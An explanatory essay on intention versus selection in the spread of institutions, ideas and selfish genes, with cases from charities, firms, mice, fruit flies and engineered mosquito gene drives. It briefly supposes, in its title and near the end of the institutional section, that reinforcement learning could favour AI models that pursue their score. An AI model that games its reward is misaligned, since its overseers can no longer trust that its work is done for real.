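# How institutions, ideas and replicators gain influence that nobody sought, and whether AI could do the same

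## Explaining growing influence by intention and by selection

Some institutions, ideas and genes become far more influential than they once were, or very hard to remove. Often somebody intended this, as when a founder built up an institution or a party fought to entrench one. In other cases nobody did, and they are common because things of their kind last longer, grow faster or get copied more often than their rivals. Biologists call this process selection. Economists and sociologists have applied the idea to firms and government agencies, and AI safety researchers ask whether AI systems could gain influence in the same way. Intention and selection can produce the same outcome, so the outcome alone does not show which one caused it.

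Either intention or selection could explain the history of the March of Dimes, an American charity. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in January 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio, and put his former law partner Basil O'Connor in charge. It used small gifts from tens of millions of people to pay for patients' care and research on viruses, and volunteers ran most of its 3,100 local chapters. One of its grantees, Jonas Salk, developed a polio vaccine, and its success was announced on 12 April 1955. The foundation had achieved its original purpose, but it did not close. In July 1958 it took on birth defects and arthritis. It later dropped arthritis and, according to its own history, formally added premature birth to its mission in 2005.

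An intentional explanation cites someone's aim to bring about the outcome, and the evidence for such an aim is unusually good here. Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, used the foundation's archives to show that O'Connor was worried about obsolescence in 1951, when Salk had only begun work on the vaccine. Over lunch he compared himself to the head of General Motors with a car about to go out of date, and he asked Melvin Glasser, whom he had worked with at the Red Cross, to be "in charge of worrying" about what came next. Glasser commissioned surveys. In early 1954 Gallup asked 2,000 people which other health problems they thought important, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. Glasser then drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. One was that the disease should threaten people of every region and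 class, so that the foundation could keep raising money through many small gifts. The leaders rejected geriatrics, which O'Connor expected the public to see as welfare, and mental illness, for which they could think of little that volunteers could do.

A selectional explanation explains an outcome by the greater survival, growth or copying of whatever tends to produce it, so here it starts from many charities rather than one. Suppose the causes that charities are founded for are sometimes won or go out of fashion. A charity with a headquarters, local chapters and a way of raising money for almost any cause can carry on, while one without these closes. Decades later, a good many of the surviving old charities will have changed purpose at least once, even if each drifted into its new work by accident. Glasser spoke of hundreds of American organisations that had changed their function. A British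 polio research fund founded in 1952 similarly turned to children's medical research in general, while an older British polio charity kept its focus on people living with the disease's late effects.

Selection also played some part in the foundation's own history, because its leaders proposed several missions and donors had a good deal of influence over which one lasted. The 1958 plan did not go as its makers expected. Donations had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and then fell for ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent, and in 1960 O'Connor stopped paying for polio patients' care. The public regarded arthritis as an ordinary part of old age, and income rose again only in 1965, after the foundation had handed arthritis to another body and settled on birth defects.

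This foundation took up birth defects because its leaders went looking for a cause to replace polio and chose that one. O'Connor's lunch does not explain why so many old charities work on something other than their founding cause. Explaining that requires knowing about the charities that closed, and the archive of a charity that survived is the wrong place to look for them.

### Selection by survival and selection by copying

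Influence here means how much a thing changes what happens, intentionally or not. Selection is a change in how common a trait is because things with the trait survive, grow or get copied at different rates from things without it. In ordinary speech, "selection" means choosing. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) separates that sense from the scientific one, but adds that the scientific one does not rule out choice. When a firm goes bankrupt, for example, its managers' decisions and its customers' preferences all play a part, but none of these people need to have decided what the industry should look like afterwards.

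A thing's fitness is the expected rate at which it survives, grows or gets copied. Calling something fit doesn't mean it is good. Hodgson and Knudsen pointed out that selection would still be at work if a dictator eliminated the most efficient firms.

A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose features affect how often this happens, such as a gene or a chain letter. Most institutions are not replicators. A ministry has no offspring, and if old ministries share a feature, the reason may only be that ministries without it are gone. Hodgson and Knudsen, following the theorist George Price, called this subset selection, in which an environment removes some members of a set and leaves the rest. Their example is a herd of reindeer from which a wolverine takes the slowest. The herd's average speed goes up, though no reindeer runs faster than before. Each round of removal reduces variation,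 so the process slows and eventually stops, with one sort of member left or none.

Their other form, generative selection, involves copying with variation. Moths with better camouflage leave more offspring, and the offspring differ a little from their parents, so the next round of selection has new variants to work on. This process can run indefinitely and produce things that were nowhere in the original population, whereas subset selection can only pick from what was there at the start. An institution's age is therefore not enough to show that it has become cunningly adapted to defending itself. There must also be evidence that somebody designed the defences, or that they were copied, with changes, from one body to the next.

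The two forms can occur together, because parts of an institution may be copied even when the whole is not. Hodgson and Knudsen counted habits and routines among the replicators of social life. The March of Dimes has not itself been copied, but some of its chapters began to hold sponsored walks in 1970, the idea caught on, and the walks grew into a national event. The walk was the replicator, and the organisation was its host, meaning what a replicator relies on to be copied.

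Hodgson and Knudsen added the condition that a claim of selection must be a claim about causes. An avalanche may kill the slower half of a herd only because of where the animals stood, and the count of survivors will look the same as if a wolverine had caught the slow ones. Biologists use the word "sorting" for the observation that some kinds survived more than others. To call it selection, someone must also show what removed the others and why it affected one trait more than another.

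### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, who had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project and as a science journalist before he turned to evolution, published an equation that splits the change in a population into a part put down to selection and a remainder. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gave it in the following form:

Δz̄ = Σ (Δqᵢ) zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′ (Δzᵢ)

The subscript i labels the types in the population. Type i's share of the population at the start is qᵢ, and qᵢ′ is the share of the later population that descends from type i, or that consists of it if its members merely persist. The trait has the value zᵢ in type i, and z̄ is its average over the population. Δ means "change in", and Σ means "add up over all types".

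The left side is the total change in the average. The first sum on the right holds each type's trait fixed and lets only the shares change. This part is attributed to selection, though it also includes chance shifts in the shares. The second sum adds up the changes in each type's own trait, weighted by the new shares. Gardner (2020) called this part transmission in *Price's equation made clear*. It covers anything that changes the types themselves, including learning, faulty copying and deliberate changes of policy.

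Suppose a population starts with groups of equal size. Half spend 10% of their effort on recruiting and do not grow, while the other half spend 30% and grow by 20% a round. Average effort, weighted by size, starts at 20%. After one round, the groups that recruit more have size 1.2 and the others have size 1. The larger groups' share of the population has risen from 50% to 1.2/2.2, or about 54.55%, and the others' share has fallen by the same 4.55 percentage points. The first sum is 0.0455 × 30 − 0.0455 × 10, or 0.91. The second sum is zero because no group has changed its conduct, so average effort rises to about 20.9%.

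| Round | Share held by groups that spend 30% | Average effort on recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 27.2% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 29.5% |

No group here learned to recruit harder, and no leader grew more ambitious, though an observer who saw only the right-hand column might well conclude otherwise. If no group had grown and every group had decided to put another 0.91 percentage points of its effort into recruiting, the average would also have risen to 20.9% in the first step, but the first sum would have been zero and the whole change would have been in the second. The two sums can also have opposite signs. If the growing groups reduce their recruiting effort from 30% to 28% as they expand, the second sum becomes −1.09, which outweighs the 0.91 from selection. The average then falls slightly, to 19.8%, although the groups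 that recruit more are still gaining share.

In Gardner's version of the equation, the selection part equals the variance of the trait (how spread out its values are) multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait (how much fitness rises with each extra point). The average in the table levels off because the variance shrinks as the recruiting groups crowd out the rest. The first round adds 0.91 points and the eleventh adds about 0.4. Hodgson and Knudsen's limit also applies here, so the average can never pass 30%. No group spends more than that, and nothing in the example creates one that does.

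Critics of the equation, including the biologists Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen, have dismissed it as a tautology, comparing it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Frank had earlier called it a mathematical tautology himself, but not as a criticism, since it rewrites the total change in a more revealing form. Gardner likewise held that the equation defines selection and does not predict how much of it there will be. Both replies seem right, so the equation cannot establish the example's assumptions that recruiting causes growth and keeps doing so at 20% a round for ten rounds. For real groups, someone would have to check both. The equation also does not separate intended changes from unintended ones. The second sum includes both deliberate changes of conduct and gradual changes that nobody noticed, and the groups behind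 the first sum may be growing precisely because their leaders want them to.

### Alchian on success without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian made the case for selection in markets twenty years before Price's equation. Economics textbooks assumed that firms maximise profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected that the aim of maximising profit gives a firm no guidance under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. He proposed studying how the market selects firms instead of how firms reason. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, however they came to act as they did. A firm does not need the largest possible profits to survive. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, so a poor performer can survive if its competitors are worse.

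He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one of the roads has petrol stations. Before long all the cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might call their drivers wise. If the petrol is moved to a different road, the traffic changes, though no driver has changed course. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing what the drivers think.

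Another of Alchian's examples is closer to real research. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman who answers a survey truthfully says that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to their capital will still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will come to use less labour. Alchian concluded that motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary".

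In the second half of his article, he brings purpose back in, mostly as imitation. Firms that cannot work out the best course copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Some copy badly and improve on the original by accident, and others then copy the improvement. In his scheme, imitation plays the role of heredity, innovation that of mutation and positive profit that of natural selection. So a market can have the generative form of selection even though firms do not breed, because managers deliberately copy one another.

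Alchian also showed that long survival can be due to luck, a warning that applies to explanations by selection as much as to explanations by intention. He used a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the two players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would remain after a thousand years. We therefore can't infer anything about a firm's management from its having lasted a century until we know how many firms started. Nor can we infer that selection was at work, because selection as defined above requires a difference in traits, and the last pairs of Parisians differ from the others only in their luck. For this reason fitness has to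 be an expected rate. Gardner likewise averaged over possible futures to remove chance from the equation.

The article is an argument about what could happen, and Alchian ended it by recommending that others test the idea.

### Cohen and Elster on explaining an institution by its effects

Alchian could identify bankruptcy as the process that did the selecting, but social theorists have often explained institutions by their benefits without identifying any such process. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* gives two famous cases: Émile Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity, and Karl Marx's claim that the state serves the interests of the ruling class. Critics have found the purposes in such claims mysterious because they usually don't belong to any particular person.

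The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended explanations of this form in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), and the social theorist Jon Elster attacked them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* sets out their dispute. Cohen's stock example was that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Taken literally, this puts the effect before the cause, so Cohen stated the claim more carefully. Birds developed hollow bones because they were already in a situation where hollow bones would help them fly. He read Marx in the same way, as claiming that economic arrangements last while they help a society's productive powers to develop and give way when they no longer do.

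Elster accepted such explanations in biology, where natural selection provides the mechanism, but denied that social theory had a comparable one. For him, explaining an outcome meant showing the beliefs and desires of the individuals who produced it. He wanted Marxists to use game theory, which studies how people choose when the result depends on what others choose. Cohen replied that knowing the mechanism improves an explanation, but that the explanation can be good before anybody knows it. Nineteenth-century Darwinians were right about hollow bones before genetics was developed. Elster said this was where he and Cohen disagreed, and in *Reply to comments* (Elster 1983) he complained that Cohen thought one could do without knowledge of the mechanism altogether. In the same reply, Elster was much closer to the philosopher Philippe van Parijs, who looked for mechanisms that work without intention,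 though they differed over what those mechanisms were and how much they mattered.

Cohen's example of Darwin gives him less support than he needed. Darwin did not know how heredity worked, but he had seen that offspring resemble their parents, that they vary, and that many die young. He had the outline of a mechanism and lacked only the details. Someone who says that an agency survives because its survival suits the powerful often has no such outline. But Elster's demand for beliefs and desires is too narrow. The recruiting groups' gain in the worked example can be fully explained, and the same explanation would hold whatever their members believed. Cohen came close to this point in his reply on game theory, when he said that game theory might explain who wins a political struggle, while material conditions explain whether the result lasts. Whatever people's reasons for setting up arrangements,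 selection may explain why some of them last.

### What a selectional explanation has to show

A claim that something became common or entrenched through selection needs support on four points. First, there must have been variation, since without it the selection term in Price's equation is zero. Second, some process must have removed, enlarged or copied the bearers of one trait more than the bearers of another. Third, the trait must have caused that difference. Fourth, the trait must have lasted, either by inheritance from one copy to the next or by persistence in the same bearer. Hodgson and Knudsen insisted on this last point for firms, which have to keep stable routines if bankruptcy is to select among them.

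An explanation by selection also requires enough time. In the worked example, the recruiting groups needed ten rounds to go from half the population to 86% of it. With a growth advantage of 2% a round instead of 20%, they would need about 92. If they had started as one group in a hundred with the full 20% advantage, they would need 25 rounds to reach half. A round may be a day for a message that people forward and a decade or more for a government department, so an explanation that works for the message may fail for the department because too few rounds have passed.

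Few social cases fully meet all four conditions, and the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued against expecting a clear yes or no. His *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) defines a Darwinian population as a collection of particular things that can evolve by natural selection. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book arranges these populations along a spectrum from paradigm cases to marginal ones. A population's place depends on several properties that come in degrees, including how closely offspring resemble their parents and how much success depends on a thing's own character rather than on where it happened to be. Paradigm populations can produce new and useful structures, while marginal ones do little more than change in composition.

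This is more useful for institutions than a strict definition would be. Charities vary, last for different lengths of time, and keep some of their habits for decades, but they copy one another loosely and rarely, which puts them well towards the marginal end. Selection may explain why old charities tend to have broad missions and still be a poor explanation of any elaborate feature of one charity.

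Godfrey-Smith also warned against what he called Darwinian paranoia, the habit of treating genes, or whatever else selection favours, as hidden agents with their own agendas. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had offered neither good examples nor a sustained argument, and that the phrase was propaganda against a helpful way of thinking. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, agreed that the argument was missing and set out to supply it because he thought the dangers of such thinking had received little discussion. Dennett has a point about convenience, since "The gene wants to spread" is shorter than a paragraph on differential copying, and a biologist can translate it back. The shorthand causes trouble when people can no longer translate it. Someone who believes that a bureaucracy wants to grow will expect it to notice threats, plan around them and hide what it is doing.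 If selection alone produced the growth, the bureaucracy may do none of these things, and an easy reform might stop the growth.

### Observations that separate the two

An actor that wants influence will tend to take a new route to it as soon as it learns the route has opened. A trait that spread by selection carries on as before, and the population shifts only as fast as those with a better trait outgrow the rest. If recruiting stopped bringing growth and advertising began to, the groups in the worked example would go on recruiting, while groups whose leaders cared about size would switch. By this test, O'Connor clearly acted with intention. He began to plan for a world without polio in 1951, four years before the vaccine's success and while donations were still rising, so a loss of income cannot have pushed him into it.

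In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster (1984) proposed sacrifice as a test of intention, arguing that "only intentional actors" can take one step backwards in order to take two forwards later. If something persists because of its effects, an early harmful effect should eliminate it before a later beneficial one arrives. This holds if the early loss threatens survival, but not in general. A tree spends years growing before it sets seed, and selection acts on its whole life. The test also requires that the actor foresaw the loss. Baghdady and Maddock found that the foundation's leaders had not anticipated how hard the public would find the change. Its ten lean years are therefore evidence of a mistake and of persistence, but little evidence of foresight, even though they resemble a sacrifice for a better mission.

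A population's average can change because individual members changed their behavior, or because some members shrank or disappeared while the rest stayed the same. Selection among the members cannot explain the first kind of change, while the second can happen without anyone intending it. Researchers can tell which occurred from records that follow the same members over time, including those that disappeared, but not from a survey of the survivors alone.

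Statements of purpose are weaker evidence of intention than they seem, because people explain their success afterwards. Alchian remarked that those who depart from custom and succeed "become" innovators, while those who fail become reckless. Documents written at the time are better evidence, especially when they record options that the writers considered and dropped. The rejected plans for geriatrics and mental illness are among the strongest signs that the March of Dimes chose its new mission deliberately.

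None of these observations is decisive by itself. An organisation that wants influence may miss an opening because it is incompetent or because a law bars it from the new route. And a habit of scanning for new causes could have spread because charities that had it outlived those that did not. In that case the organisation would really be ambitious, and would respond to news as other ambitious organisations do.

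An explanation by selection therefore does not rule out intention. The groups that spend 30% of their effort on recruiting may do so because their leaders want a larger following, and this would not change the calculation of their growth. Selection would then explain why such leaders are common, and their wishes would explain what they do next. The official who wants a larger budget, a familiar figure in theories of bureaucracy, may have reached the top of an agency through such selection. Similarly, reinforcement learning, which makes an AI model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score, may favour models that pursue the score.

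## Genes that spread while harming their carriers

Some genes become common even though they make the animals and plants that carry them less healthy or less fertile. Genes have no aims, so intention can't explain this. Usually, a gene becomes common because it is useful to its carriers. Most animals and plants have chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm usually receives one chromosome of each pair at random. If an organism has a gene on only one chromosome of a pair, about half of its offspring inherit it. When inheritance works this way, a gene can spread only through the success of its carriers.

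Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that can increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes in the genome, even when the organism gains nothing or suffers (Ågren and Clark, 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*). The word "selfish" refers only to this effect. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, a review by Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), describes two main kinds. Transposable elements, or mobile DNA, insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Meiotic drivers get into more than half of an organism's offspring, often by disabling the sperm or spores that lack them.

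### Orgel, Crick, Doolittle and Sapienza on selfish DNA

By 1980 biologists knew that many species have far more DNA than their genes seem to need. Some lilies and salamanders have up to 20 times as much as humans. Two articles in the same issue of *Nature* that April offered an explanation that did not require the extra DNA to be useful. In *Selfish genes, the phenotype paradigm and genome evolution*, Doolittle and Sapienza (1980) pointed out that a cell is an environment in which DNA sequences replicate and mutate. A mutation that helps a sequence last or multiply there can spread without affecting the organism. They argued that if biologists could show that a sequence had such a way of surviving, they needed no other explanation for its existence.

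The other article, *Selfish DNA* by Orgel and Crick (1980), addressed the objection that natural selection should remove useless DNA. If the disadvantage of an extra sequence equals its share of the genome, a sequence of 1,000 DNA letters in a genome of a billion puts its carrier at a disadvantage of one part in a million, and selection would take several million generations to eliminate it. Orgel and Crick compared such DNA to a parasite that does its host little harm. They expected hosts to evolve ways of limiting its spread and thought some of it would eventually become useful, but they warned against looking for a function in every piece.

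The articles drew heavy criticism, and in December Orgel and Crick replied with Sapienza, who had co-written the other article, in a paper again titled *Selfish DNA*. They suggested "parasitic" as a less irritating word than "selfish" and proposed a test. A repeated sequence is parasitic if it is common mainly because it spreads efficiently within genomes, and useful if it is common mainly because individuals with several copies have more offspring. This is a better standard than Doolittle and Sapienza's, since a sequence that could persist without helping its host may still help it. The general idea is now widely accepted. Mobile DNA is known to be the largest component of many genomes, and Presgraves and colleagues describe most of it as parasitic.

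### When a harmful gene spreads

How much harm can a gene do and still spread? Suppose a driving gene is rare, so that nearly every carrier has one copy and mates with a non-carrier. If the population is neither growing nor shrinking, the average individual has two offspring that survive to breed. A carrier that loses a fraction c of its fitness has 2(1 − c). Each of these inherits the gene with probability k, so one carrier in this generation leads to 2k(1 − c) carriers in the next. The gene spreads if

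2k(1 − c) > 1

Suppose carriers of a rare gene pass it to a fraction k of their offspring, and the gene reduces their number of offspring by a fraction c. The gene's frequency is then multiplied by about 2k(1 − c) each generation. With fair inheritance, k is 0.5 and the factor is 1 − c, so any harm makes the gene rarer. If k is 0.9 and c is 0.2, the factor is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.44. The gene's frequency rises by 44% a generation, even though every carrier has a fifth fewer offspring than it otherwise would. At that rate, the gene would go from one individual in 10,000 to one in 100 in about 13 generations.

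| Chance of passing the gene on (k) | Growth factor if carriers lose 20% | Largest loss at which the gene still spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | none |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 1.44 | 44% |
| 1.00 | 1.60 | 50% |

In the Price equation, with organisms as the units, selection acts against the gene, but biased transmission outweighs that selection. The formula gives an average, so a new driver can disappear by chance while only a few individuals have it. It also assumes that transmission is biased in both sexes. If it is biased only in males, the factor is (k + 0.5)(1 − c), which is 1.12 for the same numbers.

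How far the gene spreads depends on the effect of having two copies. If two copies do no more harm than one, the gene spreads until every individual has it and is harmed by it. The driver then has no other version of the gene left to replace. But two copies are often much worse than one. When a driver is common, its carriers often mate with each other, and some of their offspring inherit it from both parents. If these offspring die or are sterile, two copies are lost with each of them, and at some frequency these losses cancel the gains from unfair transmission. The driver then stays in the population without spreading to every individual.

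### The t haplotype in house mice

A well-studied example is the t haplotype, a block of linked genes that occupies about a third of one mouse chromosome. Geneticists discovered it in 1927, and it has probably existed for 1.5 to 2 million years. Female carriers pass it to about half of their offspring, but male carriers pass it to most of theirs. In laboratory crosses between carriers and non-carriers reported in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, 89.7% of 175 pups with carrier fathers inherited it, compared with 51.8% of 203 pups with carrier mothers.

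The t haplotype works like a poison and an antidote. Early in sperm production, its genes make products that can reach all the developing sperm and disturb a protein that the tail needs for swimming. Later it makes an altered version of that protein, which stays inside the sperm that carry t and partly restores their swimming, while the rest swim badly. A chromosome with the poison but not the antidote would disable its own sperm. Several inverted stretches of DNA prevent this by keeping the t haplotype's genes together when chromosomes exchange pieces. These inversions also make it harder for selection to remove harmful mutations, and the t haplotype has accumulated many. Embryos with two copies of the same variant usually die in the womb, and males with two different variants are sterile.

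This harm should stop t from taking over, but t should still settle at a surprisingly high frequency. Suppose two-thirds of adults carry one copy, and males pass it on 90% of the time. Then a third of eggs and 60% of sperm carry t. A fifth of embryos inherit two copies and die, and 53.3% inherit one. Of the 80% that survive, 53.3/80, or two-thirds, are carriers, the same share as in their parents' generation. At this balance, t makes up a third of the relevant chromosomes in adults.

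The t haplotype is much less common in wild mice. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, put its usual frequency at 5 to 15%. They suspected that this was because females mate with more than one male, since a male with half his sperm disabled should father fewer offspring when he has a rival. They followed a free-living population in a barn near Zurich, founded in 2002 by 12 mice, four of which carried t. The t haplotype declined there over five and a half years, even though female carriers lived longer than other females.

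Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, then tested 682 litters from the barn for paternity. They found that at least 47% had more than one father, and estimated that the mother had mated with several males in about 61%. Males carrying t did as well as other males when they had no competitors, and did worse the more competitors they had. Laboratory trials had already shown that a carrier fathers only about 11% of the pups when a non-carrier mates with the same female. Of 3,126 pups born in the barn, 11.8% carried t, compared with the 66% expected if females mated only once.

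Manser and colleagues' model predicts that t will die out once multiple mating exceeds 58%. The rate in the barn was 61%, which is too close to be sure of extinction given the uncertainty in both figures, but sperm competition clearly could hold t well below two-thirds. Carriers also seem to have left the barn more often than other mice, which may account for some of the decline. The researchers found no sign that females had evolved to mate more often in response to t, and hardly any inherited variation in how often they did. The main check on t may therefore be a side effect of mating habits that mice already had.

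### The P element in fruit flies

The P element is a piece of mobile DNA about 2,900 letters long that invaded the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* recently enough for geneticists to date its arrival. Laboratories had kept flies caught before then, and *Genetic exchange in eukaryotes through horizontal transfer* reports that no strain collected before 1950 has any trace of the element. It came from another fly, *D. willistoni*. The two species separated about 54 million years ago, but their P elements differ by a single letter, which is hard to explain unless one species recently acquired the element from the other. Collectors caught the first wild *D. melanogaster* with a P element in 1954, and by 1974 most wild strains had it.

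The P-element later jumped to a third species, *D. simulans*. Hill, Schlötterer and Betancourt (2016), in *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans*, tested 631 samples collected on three continents between 1984 and 2014. The element was rare in 2006 but present in nearly all strains by 2013. They suggested that it spread so quickly because *D. simulans* may suffer less from it or migrate more, perhaps helped by a growing trade in fruit.

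Mobile DNA can reach more than half of a carrier's offspring without disabling sperm, because it copies itself to new places in the genome. A parent with single copies on three different chromosomes passes at least one to seven in eight offspring on average, and these offspring can do the same if the element keeps copying itself. With k at 7/8, the element meets the spread condition even if it reduces its carriers' fitness by up to about 43%.

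P elements can do considerable harm. When males with P elements mate with females from the old stocks, the element moves around in the cells that should become their offspring's eggs and sperm, and breaks the DNA there. Many offspring have shrunken ovaries or testes and are sterile. According to *QTL mapping of natural variation*, males of one strain, Harwich, produce daughters whose ovaries have all withered if the daughters develop at 29 °C. The damage depends a good deal on temperature. Hill and colleagues first tried 93 pairings of *D. simulans* strains, and 36 produced daughters with malformed ovaries at 29 °C, but the effect did not appear at 25 °C. A wild population may therefore have suffered much less harm than the worst laboratory crosses suggest.

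Wierzbicki, Pianezza and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of the P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans*, repeated the invasion in the laboratory. They put the P element into *D. melanogaster* and *D. simulans* flies from 1950s stocks and kept populations of 250 for about 60 generations. In *D. melanogaster* the number of copies rose quickly and, in most populations, levelled off around generation 30 at about 20 per single set of chromosomes. In *D. simulans* it levelled off at 10 to 15. One version of the element died out within a few generations in *D. simulans* even though it had already spread through that species in the wild, so an element that can succeed evidently still risks dying out early in an invasion.

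### How small RNAs silence mobile DNA

The copies stop multiplying largely because of a defence based on piRNAs, short RNA molecules that recognise mobile DNA by its sequence. A fly's cells make these molecules by cutting up RNA from parts of the genome called piRNA clusters. According to *The Intricate Evolutionary Balance between Transposable Elements and Their Host*, the defence begins when P elements have inserted themselves in many places and one eventually lands in a cluster. The cell then makes piRNAs that match the P element, and together with PIWI proteins these can shut down the other copies, though biologists still disagree about exactly how. The defence can arise without foresight because an element that inserts itself in more places is more likely to land in a cluster.

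A mother with P elements passes the protection on by putting matching piRNAs into her eggs, and these start piRNA production in her offspring. Daughters of a P-element mother and an unprotected father are therefore normal, while daughters of the reverse cross may be sterile, although both have the same genes. Some females that are sterile at the start of adult life regain their fertility as they age and make their own piRNAs.

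Incomplete copies of the P element may be enough for protection. Hill and colleagues found P-element DNA in all 48 *D. simulans* strains that resisted the damage and in none of the 98 susceptible strains. Eighteen of the resistant strains had only incomplete copies. But the defence doesn't always develop. In *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations*, researchers introduced the P element into *D. erecta*, which had never had it, kept three populations for 50 generations, and concluded that such populations may fail to establish an effective piRNA defence.

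Besides silencing mobile elements, hosts have put some of them to essential uses, as Orgel and Crick expected, though Presgraves and colleagues consider these a minority. Geneticists have also turned the P element into a tool for moving genes into flies, and laboratories now propagate it on purpose.

### Suppressor genes and the arms race

Genomes evolve similar defenses against meiotic drivers. In the fruit fly *D. simulans*, the gene *Dox* sits on the X chromosome and ruins developing sperm that carry a Y. Males with an active *Dox* produce more than 80% daughters. Biologists rarely see this skew because many flies have a suppressor, *Nmy*, on another chromosome. *Nmy* began as a duplicate of *Dox*. Part of its sequence is repeated in the opposite direction, so its RNA folds into a hairpin. The cell cuts the hairpin into short pieces that match *Dox* and silence it.

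Once a suppressor is common, a driver has no advantage and mutations gradually destroy it, unless a new version escapes suppression. Selection then favours that version until another suppressor appears. *D. simulans* and its two closest relatives split roughly 250,000 years ago, and Presgraves and colleagues count 5 *Dox*-like genes in one of the three species and 12 in each of the other two. More distant relatives have none. Each of the three species also has two genes that make silencing RNAs, which apparently target different *Dox*-like genes. A driver can also last by moving to a new place in the genome, and one family of spore-killing genes in yeasts has survived this way for more than 100 million years.

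Suppression can be widespread in nature. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 strains of *D. melanogaster* to find out why a well-known sperm-killing driver stays rare. They had expected that flies might have lost the DNA that the driver attacks, but they mostly found suppressors elsewhere in the genome. The t haplotype is an exception. It is so old that suppressors have had plenty of time to evolve, yet surveys of wild mice have found hardly any, and the reason is unknown.

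These known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Geneticists notice drivers that skew the sex ratio or change the colour of maize kernels, but miss ones that raise their own transmission by a percentage point. Drivers that have reached every member of a species, or that suppressors have silenced, show no effect until somebody crosses their carriers with an unexposed population. Presgraves and colleagues therefore expect drive to be much more common than the known examples suggest.

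### The parliament of genes

Most organisms still seem well adapted, even though selfish elements are widespread. The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that this is because a selfish element harms nearly all the other genes in the same organism. Those genes far outnumber it, and any of them can spread by suppressing it. He called this the parliament of genes.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, examined the idea with equations and simulations of genes that increase their transmission by pushing a trait, such as the sex ratio, away from the value that is best for the organism. Their condition for such a gene to spread is equivalent to the one above. A gene that suppresses the distortion spreads in turn if it harms the organism less than the distortion does.

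In one example, a suppressor reduces fitness by 15%, and a distorter of strength d reduces it by 0.9 × d^1.5. A weak distorter with d = 0.15 reduces fitness by about 5%, less than the suppressor would, so it persists. At d = 0.4 the reduction is about 23%, so the suppressor spreads and the distorter disappears. A real suppressor that works through small RNAs probably reduces fitness by far less than 15%, so even mild distorters should be suppressed. Stronger distorters also disappear faster once suppressed. But among unsuppressed distorters, selection favours stronger ones until the extra transmission no longer outweighs the extra harm. A distorter that starts out too weak to be suppressed therefore tends to evolve past that threshold.

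Scott and West also estimated how much distortion would remain if new distorters kept appearing. They used Leigh's word "cabal" for all the genes that would gain from a given distortion. In women, the cabal that would gain from a surplus of daughters consists of the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus, about 4% of the genome. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, suppressors arise 24 times as often overall, because the other 96% of genes can produce them. Average distortion over time is then about 4% of what an unopposed distorter would cause.

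These results come from models and apply only to genes that gain by changing a trait. Scott and West explicitly exclude drivers that only disable rival sperm, and the t haplotype also fits that description. The averages also depend on suppressing mutations arising. The parliament of genes can explain why organisms mostly work well, but it does not guarantee that any particular harmful element will be stopped.

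### Engineered gene drives

Since selfish elements can spread despite the harm they do, researchers have built some, called gene drives, to reduce populations of malaria mosquitoes. The researchers intend the outcome, but the drives still spread by selection. The usual design uses CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. The drive sits inside a gene on one chromosome and cuts the same gene on the partner chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive onto the partner chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

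*A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes a drive aimed at *doublesex*, a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with two disrupted copies are sterile, but males with two are fertile and keep spreading the drive. It reached every mosquito in the cages within 7 to 11 generations, according to the report of the *Second WIN International Conference*, and egg production fell until the populations collapsed. *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* reports a later trial in which the same approach eliminated, within a year, populations with a more natural mix of ages. Resistance did not emerge.

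An earlier drive, which targeted another female fertility gene, spread as predicted for four generations but failed, declining from the eighth. *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive* attributes the decline to versions of the gene that still worked but that the drive could not cut. Mosquitoes with these versions stayed fertile, so the versions took over. The *doublesex* target is less likely to fail this way because its sequence hardly varies among related mosquitoes, which suggests that most changes to it would stop the gene from working.

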